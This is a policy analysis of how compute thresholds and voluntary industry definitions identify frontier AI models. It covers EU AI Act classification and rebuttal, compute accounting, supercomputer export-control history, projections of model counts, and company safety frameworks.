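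A developer that plans to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days would have to notify within two weeks of making that estimate, even if the run had not begun. The model would cross the threshold on day 25, and the systemic-risk duties would apply from that day. If the estimate were 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer would not have to notify but would have to keep counting, because later training could push the total over the threshold.

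In the notification, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains the calculation. It is less clear how sure a provider has to be before the two weeks begin. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series that the Joint Research Centre commissioned, propose that providers notify when they commit resources to pre-training, and ask for a clearer account of what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. A company may book a cluster and then cancel the run or change its size, so the timing determines how many notifications concern models that are never built.

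### Contesting the classification

With its notification, the provider can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The European Commission asks for benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, training methods and expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations starts in a better position than one whose model was trained with 2 × 10^26.

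A provider could also concede that its model is among the most capable but deny that it presents systemic risks. This is much harder, because the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons is still a model with systemic risk, and the refusals count only towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk. Biden's order treated safeguards in the same way. The Commission's guidelines give no example of an argument against systemic risk that would succeed.

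Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. The provider can see and respond to a draft of the rejection before the Commission adopts it. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision or designate the model later under Annex XIII.

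The procedure is poorly suited to a definition that changes as models advance, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model near the top in 2025 may be far behind by 2027, but providers can request reassessment after six months only for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The guidelines describe no similar request for a model that entered the category by crossing 10^25 operations and has since fallen behind. Its provider would have to rely on a higher threshold or lenient enforcement.

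### What counts as training compute

The Commission counts compute in two ways. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses a cumulative total that includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. For models below the systemic-risk category, including when it applies the 10^23 criterion, it counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, which spares small developers some record-keeping.

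Every operation counts equally toward the larger total, whatever its numerical precision, so training at lower precision does not reduce the count. A developer that merges existing models or starts from another model's parameters includes the compute that went into them. It can leave out the compute used for auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training. It can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

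These exclusions can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section of this reference gives

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is less than a fifth of the threshold. Now suppose that 2 trillion of those tokens came from a larger model with 400 billion active parameters, and that the developer kept only one generated sample in ten. It had to generate 20 trillion tokens. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so the synthetic data adds

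2 × (400 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total is about 1.8 × 10^25, so the small model is presumed to be one of the most advanced in the world. Read literally, the guidelines would let the developer leave out the larger figure by making the synthetic data public, which would put the same model well below the threshold. Whether or not the data is public, a developer can pass much of a large model's ability to a small one without counting the compute used to train the large model. If the small model is below the threshold, designation would be the Commission's main way to bring it into the category.

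### When another company modifies the model

When a provider modifies its own model after the main training run, the result counts as the same model, and the additional compute is added to the total. A provider that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later spends another 2 × 10^24 on improving it has therefore crossed the threshold. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

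Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. Since the modified model has the same number of parameters, the company would have to train it on about a third as many tokens as Meta did, or roughly 5.2 trillion. If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it would use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.4 trillion tokens.

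| Additional training | Compute | Share of the original | Provider, if the original figure is known? | If it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.06% | no | no |
| 2 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% | no | yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | yes | yes |

The company in the last row would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version, because the Commission presumes that a model in the category still has high-impact capabilities after a large modification. The company's technical documentation would need to cover only the modification. Whether a company counts as a provider can also depend on the original developer's openness. If Meta had not published its figures, the same work might have made the company in the middle row a provider.

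The Commission chose a relative test because it takes more compute to make the same change to a large model than to a small one. It admits that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The test is a poor guide to danger, because the very light fine-tuning that worried the California committee would use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission argues that those who make large modifications should be responsible for them because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider is expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes, including deliberate attempts to remove safeguards.

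The one-third test can also fail to cover a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP. If a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the addition is slightly less than a third of the original compute, so the company does not ordinarily become a provider, and the original developer's model remains below the threshold. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the test is only indicative.

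Providers that release a model and its parameters free of charge under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative in the EU. They lose these exemptions once the model enters the systemic-risk category. An open developer that crosses the 10^25 threshold therefore takes on more new duties than a company that was already documenting a closed model.

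### Whether to raise the threshold

The 10^23 criterion and the one-third rule appear only in guidelines that do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation. Because the guidelines are soft law, the Commission can revise them quickly. It published the final version less than two months after its consultation closed, with a figure for general-purpose models ten times the one it had proposed. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, and changing it requires a delegated act, which the Commission uses to amend details of a law under powers that the law gives it.

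Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can therefore do more than update the compute figure. The Commission describes this as a power in its guidelines, where it is "empowered" to make the change, and as a duty in its online FAQ, where it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". The two descriptions are compatible because the Commission decides what is necessary.

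France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest a classification, so a new mechanism would not make much difference unless it were quicker or easier. The Commission planned to brief the member states at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

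The best argument for raising the threshold comes from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. A threshold that tens of models exceed no longer identifies the most advanced ones. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, put the cost of training a model at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros. As computation gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross the threshold with models that are nowhere near the best. Each company could contest the classification but would have to comply while waiting for a decision, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to examine every case.

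Article 51(3) does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Of the two developments it mentions, more efficient hardware favours a higher threshold and better algorithms favour a lower one, at least if the purpose is to cover models above some level of danger. Raising the threshold to the American figure of 10^26 would remove the presumption for Llama 3.1 405B and for any newer, far more capable model trained with the same amount of compute. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but the burden of proof would shift from the provider to the Commission.

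Erben and colleagues propose a framework for adjusting the threshold through regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Regular review dates would give companies that plan training runs months ahead some warning of a change. Reviewers can still choose the wrong threshold, especially while the experts disagree about whether the category is meant to cover dangerous models or the leading ones.

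The think tank CERRE (2025) objects to compute thresholds at any level. It argues that these one-dimensional thresholds depart from the rest of the Act, which lawmakers had built around the context in which people use AI. Lawmakers added the separate regime for general-purpose models after systems such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE is right that compute doesn't measure context, but a rule based on use could generally apply only after a model's release.

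By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. One argument for waiting is that the power to enforce the rules with fines was due to begin in August, and a new threshold shortly before then would have changed which providers could soon be fined. But the threshold also determines which providers most need the safety commitments in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and waiting makes it hard for a small company to judge whether to sign them, since its classification may soon lapse.

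### What the Commission had decided by December 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. By December 2026, no designation or accepted rebuttal was publicly known, and the Commission had apparently not changed the threshold. An online edition of the Act from September still listed it as 10^25 operations. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

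There is less evidence on designations. On 27 November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. It mentioned no designation, but a workshop notice might not mention one anyway. An accepted rebuttal would be even easier to miss, because the Commission sends its decision to the provider and does not promise in the guidelines to publish it.

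The bodies that would make or prompt such decisions are operating. The scientific panel has a chair and a vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned the safety and security of models, and their recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, and the AI Office had previously relied mainly on technical discussions with providers, according to CADE's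 *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

Martino Lena complained in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (November 2026) that the AI Office was enforcing "definitions it has little power over". That is a fair criticism where conclusive safety tests are concerned, since providers still largely decide for themselves what counts as one. It is less fair about which models fall into the category, because the Commission can move the threshold, add benchmarks to it or designate a model on its own initiative.

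## How well compute thresholds have tracked capable models

The European Commission can change its compute threshold but apparently has not done so. The United States government had to raise its export-control threshold for supercomputers repeatedly in the 1990s and early 2000s. That threshold was a speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas the AI thresholds are total numbers of operations. But in both cases, officials picked a figure that progress in computing would soon overtake.

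### The supercomputer threshold

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traced the changes for Congress. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the threshold depended on the destination. The later figures below are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, where officials saw a risk that computers would be used in weapons programmes.

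| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | few supercomputers existed, nearly all of them American |
| 1994 | 1,500 | newer machines and more uses for them |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | a study expected such machines to be on sale everywhere by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | rapid technological change |
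| August 2000 | 28,000 | rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton already favoured ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips reached this speed |

According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, the study behind the 1996 figure concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become ineffective and damage the credibility of export controls in general. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 ordinary new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

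The older machines were still just as useful to an army. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. The government raised the threshold because it could no longer keep such computers from foreign buyers, and GAO complained that officials had considered the computers' availability but not the implications for national security. The AI thresholds in this reference don't depend on restricting access. A reporting duty can still work when a hundred companies can train a qualifying model, although the regulator needs more staff to read the reports.

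The controls applied to individual machines, but buyers were increasingly linking cheap computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the threshold was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS had become "outdated and invalid" as a measure. The following month Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard was left, but a 1997 statute required him to keep them. Some still defended MTOPS, arguing that an imperfect measure was better than none and at least gave everyone a common classification.

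The measure stayed in use until April 2006, more than ten years after a government-commissioned study first found it to be a poor one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted short, low-precision operations that cheap chips had begun to perform for multimedia, which overstated the chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The formula also treated a group of ordinary processors as equal to a vector supercomputer, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered far more to the military.

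The new formula counted only high-precision (64-bit) floating-point operations and multiplied the peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Computers with a weighted speed above 0.75 trillion operations per second needed a licence. This put the limit at a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion for vector machines, the kind that worried officials, and three times that, 2.5 trillion, for all others.

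The threshold still needed updating after the unit changed, and the countries that coordinate these controls agreed on a higher figure in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The new unit did not improve the reasoning behind the updates either. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the White House had not fully covered the points the law required: foreign availability, military uses and the effect on security.

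### Which models the AI thresholds cover

Many AI developers do not publish their training compute, so others have to estimate it. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch's database had a training compute figure for 44 of the 70 notable new models of 2023.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each GPT model used to be about a hundred times larger than the one before, and that the same step would have taken GPT-5 to 10^27 FLOP. This implies that OpenAI's GPT-4 used roughly 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold.

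| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 10^25 | rough estimate from the trend | borderline | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | published by Meta | yes | no |
| Grok 3 (2025) | over 10^26 | estimate by Epoch AI | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 (2025) | less than three times GPT-4's | estimate by Epoch AI | probably | probably not |
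| GPT-5 (2025) | less than GPT-4.5's | estimate by Epoch AI | probably | unclear |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | calculated from published figures | no | no |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences, because Epoch compares those models with other models and gives no totals for them.

The European threshold seems to have covered the leading models since about GPT-4, along with a growing number of others. The American threshold has been less consistent. It covers Grok 3 but probably not OpenAI's o3, although the California report on frontier AI policy named both as frontier models in March 2025. Epoch counts o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the best models of their time, and says Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than either without clearly outperforming competitors' best models.

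GPT-5 is the most awkward case for compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage in which they improve a base model. Then they found new ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These methods made extra post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

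Epoch illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training, for a total of $202 million. With the new methods, $20 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training would have been enough, for a total of $22 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. OpenAI could in theory have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors.

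Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research computing in 2024 and 9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The European Commission's method excludes failed experiments. A developer can therefore use more compute to produce a better model while the figure that determines the model's legal status falls.

### How many models will cross

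Epoch projected in May 2025 that both thresholds would soon cover a great many models. It first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run. It assumes that other developers' runs will be distributed below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. It then projects how many notable models will appear each year, draws that many training runs at random from the distribution, and counts those above each threshold.

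| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a similar approach and the same Epoch database to estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

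These counts could be too low, because Epoch includes only publicly known models that meet its criteria for being notable, and it counts a base model and its later versions once. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model in its figures, though a law might treat them as two. The counts could also be too high. Epoch made the projection before GPT-5 came out, and four months later it observed that the compute behind the best models had grown more slowly than people had expected. It thought the slowdown would be temporary, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so fast for much more than a year. Nobody seems to have published a proper count for 2026. The closest is Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were about to cross the European threshold.

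Even Epoch's conservative scenario has 61 models above the American threshold by 2030, far more than would usually be called the frontier. In its median scenario, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover only about 11 new models a year by then, and the regulator would not have to keep revising it. But older models would fall below the threshold as the largest run grew, even though they were as capable as before, and developers would need to know the size of their competitors' runs to tell whether their own models were covered.

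If trends continue, a fixed compute threshold will fall far behind the largest models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on those trends, the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times the compute of the largest in 2025. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then have used less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest model. Whether a regulator should care about such a model depends on what it will be able to do.

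### Why the link between compute and ability loosens

Researchers have found regular mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its errors when it predicts text it has not seen. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that practical abilities follow compute much less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

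Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a test with partial credit would show steady progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, since an answer to a sum is either right or wrong. The dispute changes little for a legislator, because in either case a developer can know a planned model's compute quite accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do.

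Better algorithms weaken the link further. The same article cites research which found that, for language models, improved methods are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held from October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, until October 2026, there were four doublings, so developers needed only a sixteenth of the compute:

10^26 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

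No existing model crossed Biden's threshold in 2023. By this estimate, a model as capable as one that would have crossed it then could be trained three years later with too little compute to cross even the European threshold. The nine-month figure is an average from past data, and nobody knows whether it applies equally to the dangerous capabilities the laws address.

One remedy would be to weight training compute by the efficiency of the training methods, much as officials weighted supercomputer performance by processor type in 2006. Heim and Koessler discuss this adjusted measure, called "effective compute", and consider it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Officials could tell vector processors from ordinary ones and give each type a fixed weight, but training methods don't fall into two clear types, and developers keep changing them and often keep them secret.

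Developers can also transfer abilities through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs and picks up much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation lists several other ways to derive a small, capable model from a large one, and objects that two models with identical abilities may fall under different rules. Competition also spreads the largest models' abilities quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that any frontier ability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

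Finally, a finished model can do better if it spends more compute on each answer, such as by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the European nor the American threshold counts this compute. Performance also depends on the software and tools around the model. The same model can therefore be mediocre in one setting and highly capable in another, even though its training compute is the same. Cost limits the use of long reasoning somewhat, because a developer pays for training once but someone has to pay for the reasoning with every answer.

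### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They argue that regulators need a starting point, and that it should be a number that is available before training, easy to calculate and hard to dispute. Training also costs more as compute increases, so a high threshold automatically spares universities and small companies. A developer can always use less compute, but with the same method this will usually produce a weaker and therefore less dangerous model.

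Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that, even without a threshold, a court in a negligence case could treat an unusually large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

Watching the largest training runs can also provide early warning, even though smaller models catch up later. If a dangerous ability appears first in a very large model, testing the largest models gives companies and governments time to prepare defences before the ability reaches models that anyone can download. On Epoch's estimate, they would have less than a year.

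Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari describes it, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much depends on how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler also credit her with arguing that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them.

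Their reply is convincing for harmless models above the threshold if crossing it means notifying the government and running some tests. The mistake then places little burden on a large company, and the tests will show that the model is harmless. The reply is less convincing in the European Union, where the systemic-risk duties apply at once, even while the provider contests the classification.

The filter argument is weak for dangerous models below the threshold. Later tests can correct a filter that lets too many models through, but nobody runs those tests on a model that the filter has removed. Biden's interim threshold came with no other way to bring a model under the rules. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model individually, but someone has to notice the model first. Heim and Koessler point out that other rules cover some of the risks from smaller models. Those rules help with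 specialised systems but do little about a general-purpose model that reaches the frontier with unusually little compute.

This objection is stronger after 2025 than it was when Hooker and her critics wrote. The defence depends on the most capable models being among the largest. That was still broadly true in 2025, but GPT-5 outperformed a larger model from the same company, and the American threshold probably did not cover two of the year's best models.

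Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds disagree less about obsolescence than they seem to, because Heim and Koessler also want regulators to revise the number. The supercomputer controls show that a government can revise a threshold seven times and still be behind, partly because the statute tied it to a unit that many experts had come to reject. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. That would reduce the number of models the EU covers for a few years, but it would also increase the number of capable models below the threshold.

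The same paper questions how well the numbers can be verified. All of these regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures, and none has set up an independent technical check. Outsiders could check many training runs, as the defenders say, because cloud companies already hold billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But those records do not cover developers with their own data centres, or runs divided among several providers.

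### Whether capability tests would do better

The laws are about what models can do, so it seems natural to base the legal definition on a direct test of capability, as the Center for Data Innovation and others want. Such a test would cover both GPT-5 and a distilled model, however little compute went into them. But it would have to give consistent results across developers and withstand legal challenges, and benchmarks were not designed for that.

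Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Developers of earlier models relied on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to show how good their models were. Once ordinary models score close to the maximum, such a test can no longer separate the best model from the tenth best, and a legal threshold at, say, 90 per cent would cover them all. The regulator would then need a harder test. Compute thresholds also need updating, but choosing a new number takes almost no work, while developing a good new test may take experts months.

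Hard tests give little warning before models gain a capability. Early GPT-3 models scored almost zero on arithmetic until shortly before they could do it. If a law had defined dangerous models by a similar test, even the last model before scores jumped would have looked safe.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Suppose a statute applies to every model that scores at least 95 per cent on a test of 500 problems in finding software vulnerabilities, and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. A model that solved every problem correctly would score 470, or 94 per cent, and the statute would not apply to it. A model could reach the threshold only by giving some wrong answers that matched the key. Researchers can correct a benchmark within days of finding an error, but if the statute refers to one version, the legislature or an agency has to act before the correction has legal effect.

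The score also depends on how the developer runs the test. A model that is allowed to reason for an hour and use a computer will do better than the same model when it has to answer at once. A statute would have to specify the time, the tools and the number of attempts, and those details would go out of date as fast as the test questions. A developer that wanted to stay out of the category would have an incentive to give its model only the minimum the statute required. It has less room to minimize compute, because it has to budget and pay for compute whether or not a law applies.

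American officials had a similar experience when they looked for a replacement for MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security recalls that the more rigorous formulas "raised definitional problems" or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. Officials settled on a cruder formula that people could calculate.

Capability tests are therefore a poor replacement for the compute threshold as a first filter. They can help determine which safeguards a model needs, and could also be used to classify models below the threshold as frontier models. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and with user numbers to identify the most widely used ones.

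How a statute combines the criteria therefore matters more than the quality of any single benchmark. If a model must both cross the compute threshold and pass the capability test to be covered, the faulty answer key in the example above would exempt every model. If meeting either criterion is enough, the same error would leave coverage dependent on compute alone, as it is now.

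## Industry's own definitions: the Seoul commitments, the Frontier Model Forum and company frameworks

Voluntary schemes can do without the fixed numbers and tests that hold up in court, which statutes need. The main schemes define frontier models by comparing them with other models, and mostly leave the comparison to the companies. Each company's safety framework then adds its own capability thresholds, which determine the precautions a particular model needs.

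### Definitions that move with the models

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The commitments originally covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a model that only equalled GPT-4 was not covered (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own best model. This extended the scope to companies well behind the leaders, whose new models could surpass their own earlier ones without reaching the industry frontier. But a leading company could still release a slightly weaker version of its best model without the commitments applying to it.

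The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories, from Amazon to China's Zhipu.ai, and later additions brought the total to 20. The commitments cover highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This wording is almost the same as the EU AI Act's, but it has no accompanying compute threshold.

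The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, needs a definition to decide which companies may join. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

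OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when it was among the most advanced models, so the Seoul commitments covered it. It also met the Forum's definition, because it outperformed models that had been on the market for at least a year, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

By August 2026 the most advanced models included Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. GPT-5 no longer matched the best models, so on a natural reading the Seoul definition had stopped covering it. Under the Forum's definition, a model drops out only once a better one has been widely deployed for twelve months. The Forum's comparison had therefore moved forward a year, to models widely deployed by August 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. If GPT-5 outperformed those models when it came out, the Forum's definition still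 covered it.

| Definition | GPT-5 in August 2025 | GPT-5 in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | covered | probably not covered |
| Frontier Model Forum | covered | covered if it outperformed its rivals of mid-2025 |
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | probably covered | probably covered |

The Seoul commitments don't specify whether a company should decide a model's status once, at release, or keep checking it. The Forum's definition has a different problem with models like Mythos, which Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April 2026. If that release doesn't count as wide deployment, the definition's twelve-month period hasn't started, and Mythos can't displace any older model from the frontier, however much better it is.

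Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself whether its model is among the most advanced, and the text names nobody to settle disagreements. The Frontier Model Forum decides on its own membership, and representatives of its member companies sit on the board that oversees it, so an applicant depends on an organisation that its competitors run. The Forum's definition does not specify which benchmarks count or how many a model has to win. To be admitted, a company needs a record of commitment to safety as well as a frontier model, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar margin for audits, covering systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

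### What the Seoul signatories promised to write

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

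Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may base them on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people will use the model. An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, pointed out that the text does not cover where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are sufficient, which are the most important parts of any such framework. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The leading companies were still using their own thresholds at the end of 2025.

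Twelve companies published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six signatories that did not, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight out of twenty. The difference seems to be IBM and Samsung, which signed but appear in neither of Stelling and colleagues' lists. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, though the California report on frontier AI policy counted both among the leading developers in 2025.

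### Thresholds for biological weapons at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for biological weapons in the frameworks they were using in late 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but these versions can be compared because they were in use at the same time.

| Framework | Threshold, in outline | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using such weapons | stronger protection against theft and misuse, known as the ASL-3 standard | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
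| OpenAI (April 2025), "High" level | meaningful help that lets a novice create a known biological threat | safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | company leadership, after advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | added help for people with modest resources in set scenarios, leading to more expected harm on a severe scale | a safety case, meaning a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before release | an "appropriate governance function" |

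Suppose testers find that a new model gives a biology graduate reliable help in reproducing a known pathogen. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds apply fairly directly, although someone still has to decide whether the help is "significant" or "meaningful". DeepMind also has to estimate how much harm would follow, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. It could therefore conclude from the same test results that the model was below its threshold.

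The previous version of DeepMind's framework was more specific. Stelling and colleagues found that it mentioned particular scientific protocols and a self-replicating agent, while version 3.0 refers only to "uplift in reference scenarios". For cyberattacks, DeepMind replaced two thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks with a single shared definition. DeepMind may have made these changes because of what it learned from using the old thresholds, but it published no change log or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting the thresholds or loosening them.

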